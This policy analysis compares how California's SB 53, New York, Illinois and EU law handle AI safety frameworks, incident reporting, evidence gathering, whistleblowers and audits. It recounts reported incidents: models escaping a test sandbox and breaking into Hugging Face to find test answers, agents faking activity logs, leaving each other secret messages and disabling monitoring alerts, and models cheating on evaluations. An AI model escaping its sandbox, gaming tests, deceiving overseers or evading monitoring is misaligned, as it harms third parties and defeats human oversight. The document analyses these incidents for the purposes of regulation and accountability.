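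Precise promises create a different pressure, on how a company assesses its own models. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying it created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But when a promise is too precise to reinterpret, a company under commercial pressure may interpret its test results favourably instead. Clearer promises therefore help less if the company alone decides whether their conditions are met.

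Minimum content rules are the most direct remedy for vague or incomplete frameworks. SB 53 already has a weak version, which requires a large developer to describe its approach to ten matters. Its penalty section also covers failure to publish "a compliant document", so a framework that omits its capability thresholds is itself a violation, though one with vague thresholds may still comply. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each matter, which should give enforcers a somewhat stronger basis for objecting to vague descriptions.

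Gallagher wants substantive standards and points to financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules under a federal regulator's oversight. The article cites Dean Ball for the opposite view. He sees SB 53's lack of prescription as a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. This is a serious objection to writing a fixed cyber threshold into law, but a much weaker one to rules about the form of a company's commitments. Legislators could let the company choose the threshold but require each major commitment to name the action, the condition, the evidence that will show whether the condition holds, and the person who decides.

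Reputation may also discourage vagueness. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. The maximum penalty for one violation is tiny compared with these companies' value, so a specific promise that wins customers or staff could be worth the legal risk. But the median score is 18%, so reputation does not yet seem to have produced detailed commitments across the industry. OpenAI also did not abandon its reading of the framework in February, despite public criticism.

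EU law is a stronger check, because a provider has to assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever it promises in its framework. The AI Office can ask whether the measures are adequate as well as whether the company followed them. A provider that promised almost nothing would be safer in California from a claim that it broke its framework, but would find it harder to show that it complies with EU law.

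OpenAI's SB 53 framework is also its public summary for Europe, so California's Attorney General could also enforce any specific commitment that the AI Office persuades OpenAI to add to it. But a company could put the detailed commitments only in the full version it sends to the AI Office and keep the public document general, which would leave California with no more to enforce than before.

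## Which incidents must be reported

A developer with a vague framework still has to tell the state about its worst failures, because the duty to report critical safety incidents does not depend on what the framework promises. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
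2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, other than in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in doing so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the categories on model weights and loss of control, developers must report an incident if it injures even one person. Property damage counts only in the category on catastrophic risk, and then probably only above $1 billion. If a model escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, its developer would not have to report the incident unless the model had also deceived the developer.

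California's 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's network but has not yet harmed a patient. The danger is imminent, but unless someone has been injured or the model has deceived its developer, neither the 24-hour deadline nor the usual 15-day deadline applies.

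The report can be very short. Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may amend the report but doesn't have to.

### The Hugging Face breach

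In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased prototype in a sandbox, a test environment meant to have no internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Without being told to, the models got out of the sandbox onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

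*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper, reports 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, citing Politico. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. There were no reports of physical injury, and the financial damage appears to have been limited.

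### Applying California's definition

The breach caused no injuries and only limited damage, so it does not fit the three categories that require harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the legal research institute LawAI, therefore tests the breach against each element of the category on deception.

In July, it was arguable whether the models had deceived OpenAI. They had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they might have been using every available means to complete the task, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence is stronger now. In August, an outside inquiry by METR found that the agents (running copies of the models) had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking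 a log is deception on almost any definition. An enforcer would still have to show that the deception helped the models subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, for instance because OpenAI relied on those logs. Escaping a sandbox through a software flaw would not be enough, because it defeats a control without deceiving anyone.

The exception for evaluations probably does not apply. It covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer. KQED reads it more broadly, writing that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exception. OpenAI could reply that instructing models to defeat security controls also encourages them to defeat the test's own controls.

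The breach probably did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena call this element the hardest to satisfy. Nearly every improvement in a model's capabilities raises the potential harm somewhat, and a break-in that does little financial damage falls far short of mass injury.

The argument for reporting may be stronger than they allow. The category requires increased risk rather than actual harm, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. The July models did both. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". An enforcer would still have to connect the breach to harm on the scale the statute requires.

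SB 53 also does not specify the baseline for an "increased" risk. If OpenAI had already concluded that the prototype could carry out such attacks, it could argue that the breach showed no increase in risk. On that reading, a developer that correctly judged its model dangerous would have less to report than one that underestimated the danger.

All the elements must hold, so the doubt about catastrophic risk is enough to make the duty to report uncertain.

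Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside contractor had left an internet connection open by mistake, so the models had not broken out of anything, and Anthropic had told them they were offline. On this account, the models did not deceive Anthropic, so the deception category does not apply. One of the models was also not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models.

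A later disclosure by OpenAI might fit the definition better than the breach does. According to the Associated Press's account of the state's November lawsuit, the company reported in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this during ordinary work, an enforcer could more easily show that they had subverted OpenAI's monitoring outside an evaluation. The enforcer would still have to prove deception and increased catastrophic risk.

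### The August hearing

On 10 August two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She later asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, whether the SB 53 portal had received any reports. Snow gave no number, but said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

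The public cannot answer that question because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the office's first yearly summary is not due until January 2027. An empty portal could mean either that no qualifying incidents had occurred or that developers were not reporting them.

Snow's conclusion about the breach should carry limited weight. He did not explain it, and in the exchange that followed, neither he nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned deception, the only category in the definition that the breach could plausibly meet. Bauer-Kahan listed computing power, spending, injury or death to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. The committees' background paper also leaves out deception.

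The hearing also took place before METR published its findings about the faked logs. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, told the committees that he could not give a definite legal classification until the company had finished its investigation. It is unclear whether the Office of Emergency Services reconsidered its view once the findings were public. The office's view does not bind the Attorney General or a court.

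Snow acknowledged that the public had learned of the summer's incidents through voluntary disclosure. After the incidents, the state's cybersecurity centre, part of the office, briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53. More than seven months after the law took effect, the centre was still writing its procedures for responding to serious AI incidents. The California State Assembly's *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* lists another hearing, on the law's results, for 27 October.

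### The same breach under the other laws

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. Both states' 72-hour deadlines would get them information sooner, but only about incidents that meet the definition, and it is as uncertain there as in California whether the breach would meet it.

The European rules cover more. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, with no monetary threshold, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for such disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories must also explain the chain of events, the model's part in it, their response and the root cause, and update the report until they have resolved the incident.

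The table shows what would have happened if all four sets of rules had been in force and OpenAI had discovered the incident on 21 July, the day it announced its models' role.

| Law | Does the breach qualify? | Deadline | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Doubtful | 5 August | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use |
| New York | Doubtful; same definition | 24 July | Little more than the date and a brief summary |
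| Illinois | Doubtful; same definition | 24 July | Little more than the date and a brief summary |
| EU Code of Practice | More likely, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 26 July | Chain of events, harm, the model's role, response, root cause |

In Europe, OpenAI could argue in its defence that the harm to Hugging Face was not serious, or that the Act did not cover a prototype it had never put on the market. The second argument would not apply to Sol, which was already public. The European Commission also could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the breach.

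The date of discovery can be disputed. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If that activity met the definition, California's 15-day deadline could have passed before anyone broke into Hugging Face. In New York, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the reporting period, so a company would find it harder to postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate.

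### Models in testing

OpenAI never intended to release the more capable of the two July models, a prototype, so SB 53 would not have required a transparency report on it. The incident rules do cover unreleased frontier models, but they don't cover a model that escapes before its training has passed 10^26 operations, even though its developer would already count as a frontier developer.

Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between what a developer has and what outsiders can see to grow. Developers are likely to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. The gap could widen further if those models also speed up the developer's own research.

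SB 53 addresses this problem mainly by requiring large developers to send internal-use summaries, normally quarterly, to the Office of Emergency Services. Snow said the summaries would help the state spot patterns of risk that attackers might exploit. But Arnold and Llerena point out that a duty to report only on assessments, with no minimum standard for them, gives companies a reason to test less rigorously or not at all.

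It is also unclear whether "internal use" includes evaluations, because SB 53 does not define the term. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate activities, so a developer could classify a test as development and leave it out of the summary. The stronger reading is probably that running a model to perform tasks counts as use, whatever the purpose, since the same law requires developers to consider whether a model used internally might circumvent oversight.

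Even a thorough summary could arrive weeks after an incident. If summaries were due at the end of each calendar quarter, the first one after the July breach would have been due at the end of September, about eleven weeks later.

The state may also be unable to share the internal-use summaries it receives. SB 53, as ETO AGORA reproduces it, lets the office and the Attorney General send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That provision does not mention the summaries. Keeping them confidential makes companies more willing to be frank. But Arnold and Llerena argue that information from internal use is perhaps the most likely to matter for national security, where federal agencies have more expertise and authority than the states.

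### Proposals for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Such events could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and safety or security failures. Theft of a model or loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Deception would still be enough to require a report, but incidents would no longer have to involve deception to be reportable.

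They also argue that the present rules are circular. A developer has to know whether its model was deceptive, and whether the risk has increased, before it knows whether it must report. Often only an investigation can answer those questions, yet the report is meant to alert officials who might want to investigate. They propose asking for less information about more events. A company could send a simple notice at first and a full account once it had contained the problem. They would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

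They would also give an agency a limited power to adjust the triggers by regulation, and powers to investigate. Regulators could then ask how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape and how quickly it warned Hugging Face.

OpenAI also asked for changes to SB 53 on 21 August, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's definition of a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

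This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to prove deception or catastrophic risk. It would not cover a model that hid its behaviour from its developer but stayed inside the developer's systems, or one that damaged another company's systems without exposing confidential data. A duty to monitor would still fill a gap, because California's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that does not look for incidents may never have one to report.

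Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he accepted that such safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). His objection would be weaker if the new duties applied only to large frontier developers.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and it is unclear whether any legislator took it up. Newsom has since signed two related bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither deals with incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that in September OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". It adds that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late,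 and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. That is plausible but not certain. Under the vetoed bill, a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested could count as a safety incident, even without evidence of deception. But the bill also required that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection about risk.

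### How many reports a wider duty would bring

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A rule that did would cover the routine attacks companies face that have nothing to do with frontier models. The office has to review every report a developer submits, and if most were trivial, its staff could overlook the serious ones.

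A figure from Attorney General Rob Bonta suggests that a modest expansion would be manageable. When he sued OpenAI in November, he called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". He did not specify the period, but if it was a year and five developers each reported that many, his office would receive 400 reports a year, or about eight a week. It could read that many short reports, but it could not investigate each one.

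A trigger based on deception alone could produce far more reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". If every such attempt required its own report, one round of testing might generate hundreds. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reporting for less urgent events and would let companies combine and anonymise reports.

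One option is to require developers to give prompt notice whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, and to report lesser incidents as totals in their quarterly summaries. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to give three notices after its search of 141,000 logs.

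## What evidence a regulator can obtain

The public knows about Anthropic's three break-ins because Anthropic searched its own test logs and announced what it found. A regulator would need those logs to check that the search was thorough. In most disputes under these laws, the developer will likewise hold the evidence, and the regulator will have to know what to ask for and have the power to get it.

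### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a company's framework promises, "We test every new frontier model for cyber capability before release, and we apply added safeguards to any model above our threshold." If the company says it has kept this promise, it is making four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Kind of claim | In the example | Evidence that would check it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
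| The developer published a document | The promise is in the framework, and the transparency report summarises the cyber tests | The website and saved copies of it | Anyone |
| The developer followed a procedure | It ran the tests before release and switched on the safeguards | Dated test records, minutes, release and configuration logs | The developer |
| A test gave a stated result | The model scored below the threshold | Transcripts and scoring code, or a rerun | The developer, or anyone with enough access to rerun the test |
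| The remaining risk is acceptable | The safeguards are good enough | Expert judgement of all the evidence | Nobody has a decisive record |

A regulator can check in minutes whether a company has published a transparency report, but this establishes little. A summary of cyber tests in the report does not show that the company ran them.

An investigator would check the procedure by comparing dates. If the company released the model on 10 March, the test records and the minutes approving the release should be dated earlier, and the configuration log should show when the safeguards went live. The test records must also cover the version that was released. If the company tested a checkpoint from 20 February and kept training until 5 March, the released model differs from the one it tested. Recording a cryptographic hash of the weights at each test and again at release would reveal the difference,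 but SB 53 doesn't require this. Comparing dates takes little knowledge of AI, so a small office could do it. The investigator should prefer records that the model could not alter, since METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had faked parts of their activity logs.

Test results are harder to check. Suppose the threshold is 50% on a set of 40 hacking tasks, and the company reported 18 successes, or 45%. The regulator reruns the test and gets 22, or 55%. This gap is weak evidence of misreporting, because if the model has a 50% chance of success on each task, two properly conducted runs will differ by at least four successes about 43% of the time. The transcripts of the original run are often better evidence, because they show whether the company counted its successes correctly. A rerun is more useful for finding out whether the company tried hard enough to get the model to succeed,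 since the regulator can, for instance, allow more attempts or use a better harness.

No record can prove that the remaining risk is acceptable. An investigator can ask whether the people who judged it acceptable had seen the test results, whether they consulted anyone with the relevant expertise, and whether anyone objected. The answers would help show whether the judgement was honest. To show that it was wrong, the investigator would need other experts, and the company's experts could disagree with them.

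### Subpoenas in California

California's SB 53 creates no inspection power, but the duties it imposes "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so the Attorney General keeps the office's existing investigative powers.

The most useful investigative powers are in sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code. They let the head of a state department, including the Attorney General, subpoena documents and witnesses and send written questions before suing. If a company refuses, the Attorney General can ask a court to order it to comply. Under the California Supreme Court's 1961 decision in *Brovelli v. Superior Court*, the agency must have authority to investigate the subject, the demand must be reasonably definite, and the information must be relevant. The Attorney General does not first have to show that the company probably broke the law.

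A regulator could use a subpoena to get most of the evidence about procedure, along with transcripts of past tests. It is less clear whether a subpoena could force a company to let state experts run a model. The company could withhold confidential legal advice, which gives it a reason to involve its lawyers in sensitive safety reviews. If the state sues, it can demand further documents and question witnesses under oath.

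The larger difficulty is knowing when to send a subpoena. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy memo, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group opposed copying SB 53 nationally and had a reason to stress its weaknesses, but the statute supports it on this point. Bank examiners routinely visit banks that are under no suspicion, whereas an AI developer that arouses none could go for years without any California official looking at its test records.

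Ziosi and colleagues count on public bodies to check companies' claims, but to check internal records, those bodies must rely mainly on older powers that SB 53 leaves in place. Their report also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

### Redactions and record keeping

A developer decides what to remove from a published framework or transparency report, and no agency routinely reviews the decision. Suppose the company in the example publishes its promise to test but blacks out the threshold, explaining that attackers could exploit it. Readers then cannot tell whether a score of 45% triggers the safeguards. The Attorney General could subpoena the full text, which the company must keep for five years.

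That retention duty covers only "the unredacted information" from published documents, not the test transcripts, minutes or configuration logs behind them. A company could routinely delete its cyber-test transcripts after 90 days without breaking SB 53, unless it had promised in its framework to keep them. Courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence after a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable, but the transcripts may be gone by then.

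California's vetoed SB 1047 had stronger record-keeping rules than SB 53. It would have required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol, with dated records of every revision, for as long as the model was available plus five years, and to give the Attorney General access to it. A developer that published a protocol in March 2026 and withdrew the model in March 2029 would have had to keep the protocol until March 2034. Under SB 53, the developer could probably discard the redacted passages in March 2031, although the act doesn't specify when its five-year retention period begins.

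The cheapest improvement to SB 53 would probably be to extend the five-year retention rule to records of the tests that developers promise in their frameworks. Storage costs little compared with training, and the state would not need more staff until it decided to review the records.

### The European Union's requests for information

The AI Office has a clearer process for moving from questions to testing a model. It usually starts with informal technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and providers discuss how the provider assesses and reduces risk. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can then request the documents that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any further information needed to assess compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*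 explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model. The Commission can demand access through the provider's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. According to an explanatory recital of the Act (European Union, 2024), independent experts should be able to carry out these evaluations for the AI Office. In the example, the AI Office could require the company to give it the access needed to rerun the cyber test, whereas California would probably have to negotiate for that access.

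The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests by the 26th. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

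It is not entirely clear that a company had to answer the AI Office's requests. Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply, and Mondaq describes a similar rule for some AI systems. For models, however, Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request, which suggests that a company must answer. Mondaq puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, while Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives 1% or €7.5 million. The Act as adopted in 2024 supports Mondaq's figure.

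The developers of advanced models answered, so the AI Office has not had to test the point with them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that officials were analysing the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about their models' escapes from test environments, though Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's approach to October. The office asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that it asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

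A written request can only get information that the company has, so it works best when the company also has a duty to monitor and keep records. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had sent incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall view, partly because the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that legal experts also dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On that view, the AI Office could ask about the July breach but perhaps not about a nearly identical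 escape that OpenAI stopped in time. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

By early December the Commission had only made requests. Bloomberg reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

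**Access to models and premises.** The Commission is preparing to run its own tests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts' views on "embedded evaluations", presumably tests that evaluators run from inside a developer. Three civil society groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties still rely on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

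The AI Office may have more power over products than over the models inside them. Mondaq describes the powers to inspect premises and conduct interviews as applying to AI systems, including systems that a company builds on its own model. ChatGPT seems to be such a system. Inspectors might find records about the underlying model while inspecting ChatGPT, but they would have to keep to the subject of their investigation.

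### What New York's office may demand

From January 2027, New York's new office might be able to use its rule-making power to require developers to keep dated test records or file unredacted frameworks with it. It would be harder to justify using that power to claim a right to search a developer's premises or run its models. The Department of Financial Services sends examiners into banks, but it does so under banking law, and it is unclear whether the new office could do the same at an AI company.

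New York's Attorney General can also issue subpoenas under Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. This power would apply more readily to a developer that skipped its promised tests on several models than to one that missed a single test. Illinois will rely more on outside auditors, whose yearly reports begin in 2028.

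### Whistleblowers

An employee can give the Attorney General a reason to send a subpoena and say which records to request. Suppose a company put a model on sale on 10 March, but its cyber-testing team did not run its tests until 14 March. Few outsiders could discover this, but a member of the team could easily report it.

California's special protection covers only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester clearly qualifies. A salesperson who saw the same dates would not, and it is unclear whether an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties would.

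A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 with only reasonable cause to believe that it exists. The employee can report the late test even if the model turned out to be harmless, because a developer that breaks its framework violates SB 53. The employee can also report a danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because the whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models, not only frontier models.

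The whistleblower protection applies when a covered employee reports a problem within the company to someone with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. It also applies to reports to a federal authority or to the Attorney General, who already has a whistleblower hotline. It does not cover reports to the Office of Emergency Services, journalists or outside researchers.

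California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills some of these gaps. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees it does not cover. The salesperson could therefore safely report the late test to the state. SB 53 helps covered employees most when a danger breaks no law, such as when a company follows a weak framework exactly but releases a model that its own testers think could help cause mass casualties.

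An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an order, such as one stopping a dismissal, while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend it. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by workplace notices or in writing every year. If an internal complaint accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to include that person in its quarterly briefings.

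It is unclear whether anyone has used California's reporting channel, because the reports are exempt from the public records law and the Attorney General's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office has a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former staff, whom SB 53's special rules leave out, but it works through member states' national laws and may do little for an employee in San Francisco. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower channel, so employees there depend on the general protections in section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

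### What behavioural tests cannot establish

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from Lexsi Labs, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a regulator could not verify some safety claims even if it could read every log and rerun every test. They say AI laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. Behavioural tests record how a model responds to given inputs, and a model that conceals its objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none. Passing the tests therefore cannot prove that the objective is absent.

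One study compares 21 laws and policies by the access needed to check compliance. For each one, it estimates the level of access that the evidence for compliance assumes and the level that outside testers routinely get, on a scale from observing outputs to examining a model's internals. It calls the shortfall an "audit gap". The study suggests that better access arrangements could close the gap for the EU's Article 55, but it puts SB 53 in its worst category, in which checking would take access that no independent tester routinely has.

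Seth and Sankarapu's rating of SB 53 is open to question. The act does not require a developer to prove that its model has no hidden objectives, and an enforcer can use records to check much of what it does require. Seth and Sankarapu say they are assessing whether outsiders could verify the underlying claims, not what would satisfy the law. But they also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047, although section 22757.15 of SB 53 provides for penalties of up to $1 million. They say they checked only four of the texts on their list against the originals, and SB 53 is one of those four.

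The central argument is sound as a claim about proof, but tests can still provide evidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a hidden objective after a pass = odds before × (chance that a model with one passes ÷ chance that a model without one passes).

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Each test has a 20% chance of exposing such an objective, and a model without one always passes. A model with a hidden objective then has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of passing ten independent tests. If the model passes all ten, the expert's estimate should fall from 10% to about 1.2%.

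This reasoning is weakest where it assumes the tests are independent. If the model can recognise tests and behaves well during them, it will pass all ten as easily as one. The ratio is then 1, and the expert's estimate should stay at 10%. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models distinguished tests from real use, so this is a practical concern. An enforcer should ask whether the company's tests could have caught a model that could recognise them.

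Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns in the model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one response in a thousand is deceptive, roughly ten of every eleven flagged responses would be honest. A probe would then be more useful for choosing what to investigate than for proving a violation.

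They propose a voluntary pilot in which researchers would use probes, alter parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. An independent tester would repeat the work on secure hardware, using pass marks set in advance, and publish the result whatever it was. They say the easier parts are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set is not yet practical for the largest models. They accept that the new evidence could prove as fragile as the old, in which case they think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

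Their argument still allows an enforcer to check most of the example promise, because the enforcer can establish whether the company published it, ran the tests before release, reported the scores accurately and switched on the safeguards. A model's behaviour can also prove that it has a dangerous capability, for example if it breaks into a well-defended network. The Attorney General probably cannot disprove a company's claim that its model has no hidden objectives, but could subpoena the evidence behind the claim. If the company had run only tests that the model could recognise as tests, its claim might be a misleading statement.

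## What independent audits can establish

If officials can request a developer's records only when they already suspect wrongdoing, they may never request them. An independent auditor could read the same records every year. But people use "audit" for two different jobs, only one of which is mainly about checking whether a developer has kept its promises.

### Auditing a company and evaluating a model

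In a model evaluation, testers give a model questions or tasks and study how it responds. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, mostly by reading records and interviewing staff. If a company promises in its framework to run cyber tests before every release and add safeguards above a threshold, an evaluator can determine whether a model is above the threshold, and a compliance auditor can determine whether the company kept its promises.

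A company can follow its own safety framework and still have an unsafe model, or break the framework and have a safe one. If it releases a harmless model without the testing its framework requires, it has broken the framework, even though an evaluator will find nothing wrong with the model. If the framework sets a very high threshold, the company can keep every promise and still sell a dangerous model.

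Law firms' summaries sometimes blur the distinction between auditing AI models and auditing developers' compliance. DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models". FMG's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes the same audits as checks on whether developers comply with their own frameworks, and Latham & Watkins also calls them compliance audits.

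Compliance audits depend less on the unsettled science of testing AI than safety evaluations do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, as saying that it is "very difficult" to learn much from evaluations about how a model behaves outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. A compliance auditor can ignore these problems when the due date and the test date show that a company ran a test four days late. But if the framework promises "adequate" safeguards, the auditor also has to judge the science.

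### The audit clause California dropped

SB 53 included an audit requirement for about seven weeks. Wiener agreed to add it in July 2025 as part of a package of amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's analysis compared the bill as it stood to letting students grade their own exams. The committee accepted that few firms could yet do audits, so it set the start date at 1 January 2030 to give the market four years to grow. It also considered creating demand for AI auditors a proper use of industrial policy.

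The clause would have required a large developer to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety protocol (the bill's earlier name for a framework) over the past year, and identified any parts of the protocol that were too unclear to judge compliance.

The second question might have been more useful. An auditor would have had to point out vague promises every year, and a developer that left them vague would have had trouble claiming that nobody had noticed.

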